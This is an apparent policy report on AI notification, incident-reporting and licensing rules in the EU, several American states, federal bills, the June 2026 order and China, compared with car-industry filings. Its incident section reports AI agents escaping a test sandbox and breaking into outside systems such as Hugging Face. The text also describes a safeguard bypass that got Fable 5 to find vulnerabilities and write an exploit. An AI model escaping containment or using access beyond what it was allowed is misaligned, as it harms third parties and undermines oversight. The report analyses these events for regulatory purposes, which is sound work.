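Operations per day = (3×10^26) ÷ 90 ≈ 3.3×10^24

Days to reach 10^25 (EU) = 90 ÷ 30 = 3

Days to reach 10^26 (American states) = 90 ÷ 3 = 30

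The company knows on 4 January that it will cross the European threshold, so its notice is due by 18 January, two weeks before training begins. Even if it could claim not to know until it crossed the threshold, the notice would be due in mid-February, with about ten weeks of training left. The company must also give New York and Illinois its disclosure statement before it does any of the development there, or by 1 June if all the work takes place elsewhere.

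| Filing | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty for silence | Can the recipient stop the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice of the model | European Commission | Two weeks after the company knows it will cross 10^25 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not by rejecting the notice; a separate power covers restriction and recall |
| EU: serious incident | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | As above | As above |
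| California: framework and transparency report | The public | Framework kept current; report by the day of release | $1 million per violation | No |
| California: risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation | No |
| California: critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
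| New York: disclosure statement and fee | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Before activity in the state; then every two years | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | No |
| New York: critical safety incident | Same office | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois: disclosure statement and fee | Emergency management agency | Before activity in the state; then every year | $1,000 a day plus unpaid fees | No |
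| Illinois: critical safety incident | Same agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois: audit report | The public, the agency and the attorney general | Yearly from 2028; 30 days after receipt | $1 million, then $3 million | No |

New York and Illinois require a framework, a transparency report and summaries of internal risk much like California's, so a developer could use one set of documents in all three states with small changes. The Illinois figures for renewal, daily penalties and the 30-day limit come from the engrossed bill.

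For this company the American penalties are small. A full year without registering in New York would cost $365,000, less than 0.04% of its revenue, and California's maximum for one violation is 0.1% of revenue. The European maximum is $30 million. A company that cared only about fines might decide it could afford not to register in New York, but it would also have to consider its reputation, its other regulators and the chance that an employee would tell the state.

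### The agent incidents of July 2026

The first serious test of incident reporting came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing risky software, and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models were involved, one of them an unreleased prototype, and that the company had deliberately not enabled safeguards for the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

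OpenAI would have met any of the American deadlines. In its technical report of August 2026, it wrote that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that it discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Counting from discovery, California's 15 days ran until 4 August, and a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July. The worse delay was the week or so after the attack when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, which a deadline that starts at discovery cannot shorten.

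It is doubtful, though, that California law required a report at all. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, model weights without authority, resulting in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

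Breaking into a website does not normally injure anyone, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the cases could qualify only on the basis of deception. OpenAI's case might qualify if the agents deceived the company to get out, and if a test of hacking skill does not count as a test designed to elicit deception. Anthropic's case is weaker because its models used a connection that people had left open. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

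LawAI has argued that the incidents in which OpenAI's agents entered outside systems exposed gaps in European reporting. One possible gap is that the Act excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The unreleased prototype may therefore have been outside the Act when it did the damage, even though Article 52 can require notice of a model before training ends. The other model might have been covered if it was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI would then have had to decide whether the break-in had caused serious harm to property or breached a fundamental-rights law, neither of which is obvious.

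Legislators wrote these definitions to spare officials too many minor reports, which is a sensible aim. But under them, an AI agent can break into several companies and its developer can still reasonably argue that it owes the government no report. A report would be most useful after a near miss, because the next escape might do more damage.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out how the duty has worked in practice. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so the public record will not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals from 1 January 2027. New York's equivalent requirement begins a year later, and the engrossed Illinois bill sets a start date of January 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers will soon be able to tell which one is behind an anonymous entry about a well-known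 incident. The Commission does not have to publish its requests to developers for information, so the number that become public would be a poor guide to its activity.

### Costs and delays so far

Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with any of these laws, or to have traced a delayed release to one of them. The effects of the New York and Illinois laws cannot be measured yet. In California, the extra work may be small for established companies. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently. A developer can also meet the transparency duty with the model card it would normally publish at release.

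Fees could cost developers more than the paperwork. New York will charge large frontier developers the full cost of running its scheme. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split this equally, each would pay $500,000, five times the lowest estimate for the federal rule's paperwork. If only five registered, each would pay $1 million. An annual audit by specialists in frontier models will presumably be expensive too.

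None of the four laws has a waiting period, so any delay would have to come from something else, such as lawyers reviewing a public report or a company deciding to follow its own framework. Comparing developers above and below the $500 million threshold is unlikely to settle whether the laws cause delays, because there are so few developers that one unusual company could change the result.

### Federal proposals in December 2026

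The FRONTIER Act would create a national version of these duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. Under the bill as introduced, every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and notify the Commerce Department of critical incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo yearly audits, and the very largest would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them on an ongoing basis. The bill sorts developers by their AI spending as well as their revenue, so a well-funded start-up that is exempt from most of SB 53 could face the heavier duties.

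Its definition of an incident is also wider than the states'. It would cover unauthorised access to model weights, a model's deception of its developer and loss of control, even if nobody was harmed. The escape of OpenAI's agents would very probably have qualified.

Section 8 of the bill goes beyond notification and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer would get an expedited hearing at which the government had the burden of proof. An incident report would not automatically trigger this process. Only the outside bodies that assess the very largest developers would have to refer an imminent danger to the Secretary, and the bill gives the department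 no subpoena power to follow up on a report that lacks detail.

In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Trahan has since begun to rework the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the new version. Under the July version, companies could have hoped to exchange three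 state regimes for one federal regime. The November version would leave stricter state rules in place, which weakens one of the industry's main reasons for supporting a federal law.

Any bill the present Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

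Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, but it takes a different approach. *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) describes it as requiring certain developers to maintain the ability to shut down covered systems. This is a design rule, like requiring cars to have brakes. It would make a government order to stop a model easier to carry out, but whether it amounts to a power to block depends on who may order the shutdown and on what grounds.

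Anthropic has also shared a draft bill privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that covered developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and notify the Commerce Department of major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department. Anthropic based the draft on a framework that covers companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget of more than $1 billion.

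The draft would give the department a narrower power to block models than Amodei seemed to want in his June essay. The department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. The danger would have to be foreseeable and near, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The draft leaves out automated AI research, the fourth danger on Amodei's list. A developer could release its model unless the government won in court, whereas aircraft and drugs need approval first. Baker Botts observes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed came near those levels of harm. After an escape like the one in July, the department would have to convince the judge that something much worse was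 about to happen.

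## Filings that worked as permission: the American order of June 2026 and China's model registry

No American AI law requires developers to wait for an answer from the government, but in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models and OpenAI held back a third until officials in Washington were satisfied. That same month, President Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI. China achieves a similar result by requiring the regulator to accept a company's filing before the company opens a chatbot to the public.

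### Section 3 of the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Most of the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer systems against hackers. Section 3 deals with new models, and it gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework through which a developer could:

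- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

This framework invites companies to hand over the model itself, whereas Biden's rule had asked them to answer questions about their models. It is also harder to predict whether a model will meet the threshold than it would be with one based on computing power, because a developer cannot know in advance how the model will score on a secret test. The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the general public might wait longer. The order neither requires companies to take part nor sets a penalty for staying out.

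Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause applies only to section 3, but section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have by law. The Commerce Department used some of that authority against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited executives to a signing in late May, then cancelled it after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs, although the draft contained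 the same disclaimer as the final order. Sacks defended the order once the period was cut to 30 days, saying that companies could now comply without delaying releases and that the order was meant for large jumps in hacking ability, not every new version of a model.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations using it for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent the weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms.

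At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. HSF Kramer, a law firm, says the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

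The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was. According to Sacks, whose account Rozenshtein (2026) sets out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the technique gave users something close to a working cyberweapon, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

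Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed only minor flaws. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI and one from a Chinese company, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Nearly 80 cybersecurity specialists also asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that Anthropic's models were good but not uniquely good at finding flaws. Anthropic had an interest in the result of its tests, but it described them in enough detail for others to check. The government has not published its own evidence, and Anthropic says it received only a verbal account at the time, so the case for the directive rests mostly on what officials told reporters.

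The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often.

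Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with the model's safeguards. It would provide staff and computing power for the testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Licensing authorities also often grant permission in return for conditions.

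### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. The company had told the government about its plans and shown officials what the models could do. At their request, it began the preview with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

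No public document shows the government using a legal power against OpenAI, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its main product within hours of receiving a letter. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases.

### The legal power behind the directive

The letter to Anthropic was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which had drafted Biden's reporting rule, can use one to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. At a House hearing in July, the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

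Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds in the letter:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

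Both are open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners everywhere, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user only sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The bureau had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

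Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. The rules on disclosing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer with enough time can reconstruct much of the source code from it. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled disclosure, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying should make access to a chatbot one.

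Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained the information needed to build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted entire models and did not mention particular answers. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the suit much less urgent.

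### The framework and the September accord

All of this happened before the voluntary framework was ready. An official said in early August that it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration still had not published it on 10 September.

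A hacking test's questions can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass, but that reason does not apply to the procedure, the deadlines or the right to object. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes a coalition of groups from left and right that asked for the framework to be published, and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Newcomers have to guess at the rules, which puts them behind companies that have read them and can plan their releases accordingly.

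The administration's next step went in a different direction. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
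2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor;
4. an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) on 3 December to agree dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January 2027.

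None of the four layers requires a company to file anything with the government or wait for its consent. The accord is lighter than any of the state laws, which at least carry penalties. An agreement for companies to police themselves suggests that American policy has not moved steadily from notification towards licensing. But the accord leaves the June framework in place, and the Commerce Department can still send another letter.

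### Whether this amounted to licensing

For 18 days, the letter legally required a licence for foreigners to access Fable 5. The claim of de facto licensing is broader because it concerns developers in general.

Dean Ball had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and in late June he declared the prediction correct in *What Should Be Done*, a post on his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball has a connection with OpenAI, one of the two companies affected, and the post opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI. He regards the risks behind the government's actions as real, but he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to obtain approval. He expected officials to answer every request with "no" until they had a safety standard. That was too pessimistic, because Fable 5 was back within days and OpenAI had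 approval by 8 July, several weeks before the framework was finished.

The libertarian Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it could be worse than formal approval, because a drug regulator has to decide on technical grounds, give its reasons and allow an appeal, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He also argues that companies that refuse testing will probably face retaliation. The Fable case does not support this second argument, because Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards before the launch and received the directive anyway.

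The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, emphasises the danger of favouritism. Officials who choose trusted partners in secret could give early access to one political party and deny it to another, or delay a company while its competitor goes ahead. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so it was reasonable to suspect a grudge. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken that suspicion somewhat, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

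The administration says it faced one urgent problem with one product. According to Sacks, officials first asked for a fix, and the controls were meant to end as soon as Anthropic made one. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable abilities. This suggests an emergency measure more than a system of review. It also makes the measure harder to justify, because a comparable model would have posed much the same danger.

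The request to OpenAI supports the critics better than the directive does. OpenAI had a finished product and a planned launch date, yet it waited for officials who had cited no legal power to stop it, which fits the definition of de facto licensing. The directive came after Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so it resembled a recall more than preclearance, which happens before a release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, nevertheless calls the directive the mandatory preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed.

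The evidence covers two companies over about four weeks. An editorial from *The Economist*, reprinted in Mint, says America "has started licensing AI releases" and is unlikely to stop. Outsiders cannot easily check that prediction while the framework stays secret, because a company quietly waiting for approval looks the same as one still testing its product.

### Whether notification caused the blocks

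In Anthropic's case, the government's information came from Amazon's researchers, and its claimed legal authority came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Commerce could therefore have sent the letter even if Anthropic had told Washington nothing before its launch. Repealing section 3 would not have prevented the letter, and the disclaimer in section 3(c) did not prevent it either.

Notification mattered more in OpenAI's case. Officials knew about GPT-5.6 before the launch because OpenAI had told them, and they asked for the delay after seeing what the models could do. Their influence came from a power unrelated to the filing, but the filing gave them a convenient time to intervene. Without the filing, they might have acted after the launch, as they did with Fable 5, which would have been worse for customers who already depended on the model.

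Hadfield and other supporters of registries are right that a duty to inform does not create a power to refuse, but critics are right that information becomes more useful to a government that already has such a power, even one designed for another purpose. A notification law could reduce the risk by restricting what officials may do with the filings, as OpenAI asked in its 2024 comment on Biden's rule. It would also have to specify whether agencies may use export controls to delay a domestic release. Anthropic, Ball, Cato and the Center for American Progress all want Congress to act, and the bills now before it would set conditions for stopping a model.

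### What the delays may have cost

Nobody has published an estimate of the losses from either delay. Ball argues that a developer recovers much of a model's cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and prices fall. Suppose this period lasts 120 days and sales are spread evenly over it.

Share of the selling period lost = days of delay ÷ 120

| Delay | Days | Share of a 120-day selling period |
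|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited preview to reported green light | 12 | 10% |
| Fable 5, from shutdown to return | 19 | 16% |
| The June order's full 30 days | 30 | 25% |
| The May draft's full 90 days | 90 | 75% |

If the model would have earned $1 billion in those 120 days, the 12-day delay would put about $100 million of revenue at risk. That is a thousand times the lowest estimate of what a company would have spent each year on paperwork under Biden's rule. These figures are upper limits because Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models in the meantime, and some sales were only postponed. A government test can also run alongside the company's own final tests, in which case 30 days of access need not delay the release.

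The controls on Anthropic also hurt its customers. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost that access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Politicians in Britain and France cited the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American technology. If foreign buyers act on that advice, American developers could lose sales long after the government has lifted the controls.

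### China's filing system

China's system grew out of an ordinary notice requirement. Under 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service could influence public opinion had to send details of its algorithm to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days after launch. If the papers were complete, the regulator had 30 working days to issue a filing number.

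In August 2023 the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services extended this duty to chatbots and similar products, and also required a security assessment. The official term remained *bei'an*, which roughly means placing something on record. In practice the filing has become an approval, because officials test a service before they issue a filing number, and companies wait for the number before they release the service to the public.

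The duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Interim Measures exclude research and internal use, so a company does not have to announce a training run. The process has four main steps.

1. The company assesses its own service. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, which range from content that undermines the socialist system to discrimination and breach of copyright.
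2. It checks its training data and its model's answers. Reviewers must find at least 96% of a sample of 4,000 items of training data acceptable. In a sample of 1,000 test questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer.
3. It sends the results to the provincial office of the regulator with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its terms of service. Officials there can put their own questions to the model.
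4. The national regulator reviews the file and, if it accepts the service, issues a number and adds the service to a public list.

An application that only uses a model already on the list can register locally through a simpler process, which spares many small firms the full one. The 2024 standard requires a service built on another company's model to use one that the regulator has accepted, which keeps most foreign models out of Chinese consumer products.

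By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them during that year, or about 20 a month. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures count services, many of which are specialised tools for law, medicine or education, so they are a poor measure of the number of frontier models. The regulator does not publish how many applications it refused or how many companies are waiting.

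There is no official average for how long the process takes. The 30 working days in the older rules are a poor guide, since they begin only when the papers are complete and do not allow for rounds of testing. In July 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, then passed on the second attempt, and that the whole process took months. The search company Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public at the end of August. Part of that gap came from waiting for the rules, which took effect two weeks before the opening.

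China's numerical pass marks supply some of what Ball and Londoño found missing in Washington, because a developer can run the tests and see roughly how its results compare with the pass marks. The Hangzhou company's experience suggests that the outcome is still unpredictable. Most of the Chinese tests concern what a service says to the public, including about politics, while the American benchmark under the June order concerns what a model could do to a computer network.

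### What the pace of Chinese releases shows

Chinese developers have kept producing capable models through more than three years of mandatory filing. *The Economist*'s leader puts China's best models only months behind America's, and most of them are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. This is strong evidence against the claim that any requirement for official permission before release halts an AI industry.

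It is much weaker evidence that the filing places no burden on developers. The duty begins when a company offers a service to the Chinese public, whereas foreign observers usually date a Chinese model from the day its developer posts the weights online. They can therefore count a model as released on time while Chinese users are still waiting for the service. It is also hard to separate the filing's effect on the pace from other influences. American export controls slow Chinese developers by limiting the supply of advanced chips, while the exclusion of foreign models protects them from competition at home. Outsiders also notice the successful companies, and a start-up that gave up during the filing would leave no release to count.

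A better test would compare when each model's weights or overseas service appeared with when Chinese users could first use the model. A consistent gap would give a rough estimate of the delay the filing causes, if researchers could separate that delay from companies' own decisions about where to launch first. The test would still miss products that companies never built because they expected the regulator to refuse them.

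## Cars: what a maker and a dealer must tell the government

An American car needs about half a dozen government filings, while a Chinese chatbot needs only one, which works as an approval. The car filings go to separate offices, some of which can only put the papers in a database, while others can keep the car off the market. People who compare AI rules with "selling a car" usually don't distinguish between these filings. The duties are easier to judge one at a time, so this section takes them in roughly the order they apply to a new car model.

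### From the factory to the buyer

Suppose a new American company builds a petrol car and sells it through a dealer in Texas. Its least demanding duty is to register with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, under a rule that dates from 1971. According to NHTSA's *Domestic Manufacturers (49 CFR Part 566)*, the company must send its details within 30 days of starting manufacture, which the agency expects to take 15 minutes. The company may therefore have been making cars for a month before it files. It files once, but must report any later change within 30 days under the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules. NHTSA publishes the information and uses it to find the maker if a car has a defect.

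The maker faces an earlier deadline for the vehicle identification number (VIN), the 17-character code on every car. At least 60 days before the first car goes on sale, the maker must tell NHTSA how to decode its VINs, so that officials can work out who built a car, in which plant and with what features. NHTSA's *VIN Requirements (49 CFR Part 565)* estimates that this takes one hour. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) says the agency "will not routinely provide written approvals" and will contact the maker only if the filing needs correcting. The rule gives NHTSA no grounds for objecting to the car, so the 60 days are advance notice rather than a waiting period.

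The company then certifies that its cars meet every federal safety standard that applies to them, and attaches a permanent label saying so to each one. Under this system, called self-certification, the company doesn't have to send NHTSA its test results or wait for a reply. NHTSA describes the certification as "subject to oversight from the agency". Officials can buy a car and test it, demand the data behind the label, and order a recall if the car doesn't meet the standards.

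The rules for exhaust emissions are much stricter and require government approval. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains that, under the Clean Air Act, it must issue a certificate of conformity before a car may legally enter commerce. The maker groups together cars with similar engines and emission controls, tests a representative vehicle, submits the results and pays a fee before the review starts. The certificate covers one model year. The company may build cars while it waits, but the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to tell the agency when production will begin, allow inspections and tests, and sell none of the cars until the certificate takes effect. In February 2026 the agency repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles, along with the related reporting and certification requirements (EPA, 2026). It kept the limits on pollutants that directly harm health,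 so a petrol car still needs a certificate.

A car dealer in Texas needs a state licence, which the state can refuse or revoke. When someone applies to open a new franchised dealership, an existing dealer of the same brand in the same county or within 15 miles can protest, and the applicant must then show good cause for the new outlet. Texas also bars carmakers from owning dealerships, so Texans have had to buy Teslas online from out of state, even those built in Austin. Neither rule does much for safety, and they give critics of licensing a strong example of established firms using a licence to keep out competitors.

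After selling the car, the dealer has 30 days to apply for a title, which proves ownership, and for registration, which puts the car on the state's list and supplies its plates. The county office can reject the application if a document, a fee or proof of insurance is missing, but it does not judge the car's design.

If the buyer pays more than $10,000 in cash, the dealer must also send Form 8300 to the Internal Revenue Service within 15 days, giving the buyer's name, address and taxpayer number. An ordinary personal cheque doesn't count as cash, so most sales don't require the form. It is purely a notification, aimed at money laundering and tax evasion. Other businesses that take this much cash, such as jewellers, must file it too.

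| Duty | Who acts, and when | Instrument | Can the recipient stop the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer identification (Part 566) | Maker, within 30 days after production starts | Registration | No |
| VIN information (Part 565) | Maker, 60 days before the first sale | Notification | No, but it can ask for corrections |
| Federal safety standards | Maker, by a label on each car | Self-certification | Not in advance; it can order a recall |
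| Emissions certificate | Maker, before sale, for each model year | Approval | Yes |
| Dealer licence | Dealer, before trading | Licence | Yes, by refusing or revoking it |
| Title and registration | Dealer, within 30 days after the sale in Texas | Registration | No, but it can withhold plates if papers are missing |
| Form 8300 | Dealer, within 15 days of receiving the cash | Notification | No |

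Someone who sells a used car privately has less to do. In California, the seller must report the sale to the Department of Motor Vehicles within five days of handing the car over. Most people probably picture this rule when they hear that anyone who sells a car has to tell the government.

The maker's two lightest filings take 75 minutes in total. The Commerce Department estimated that the quarterly AI reports it proposed in 2024 would take each company at least 333 hours a year on average, more than 250 times as long. The emissions certificate is a fairer comparison for a demanding AI rule. EPA's *Fees Information for the Motor Vehicle and Engine Compliance Program (MVECP)* lists a fee of $32,939 for a federal passenger-car certificate, up from the 2020 baseline of $27,347 in the Code of Federal Regulations.

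Fee per car = $32,939 ÷ number of cars sold under the certificate

This comes to 66 cents a car for a model that sells 50,000 a year, and $329 a car for a workshop that sells 100. The agency reduces the fee when it would exceed 1% of the cars' projected retail value, which protects the smallest makers. New York, which plans to recover the full cost of its AI office from a handful of developers, could offer a similar reduction if smaller firms ever come within the plan's scope. The fee doesn't include the emissions tests or the engineering needed to pass them, which cost much more.

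### Self-certification without a steering wheel

Tesla's Cybercab, a driverless two-seat taxi with no steering wheel, mirrors or pedals, is an unusually hard test of self-certification. Tesla certified the vehicle itself and began carrying passengers in it in Austin in September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation the next day to examine the data behind the certification (Condon 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*). Condon adds that the agency audits a certification only when it suspects a violation of the rules.

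On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. One concerned the federal brake standard, which requires drivers to work the brakes with a foot control. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that Tesla asked for eight more weeks, received one month, and marked its entire response as confidential business information. The public therefore knows that Tesla considers the Cybercab legal, but not why. Officials can read the answers, and they could demand them without first proving that anything was wrong with the car.

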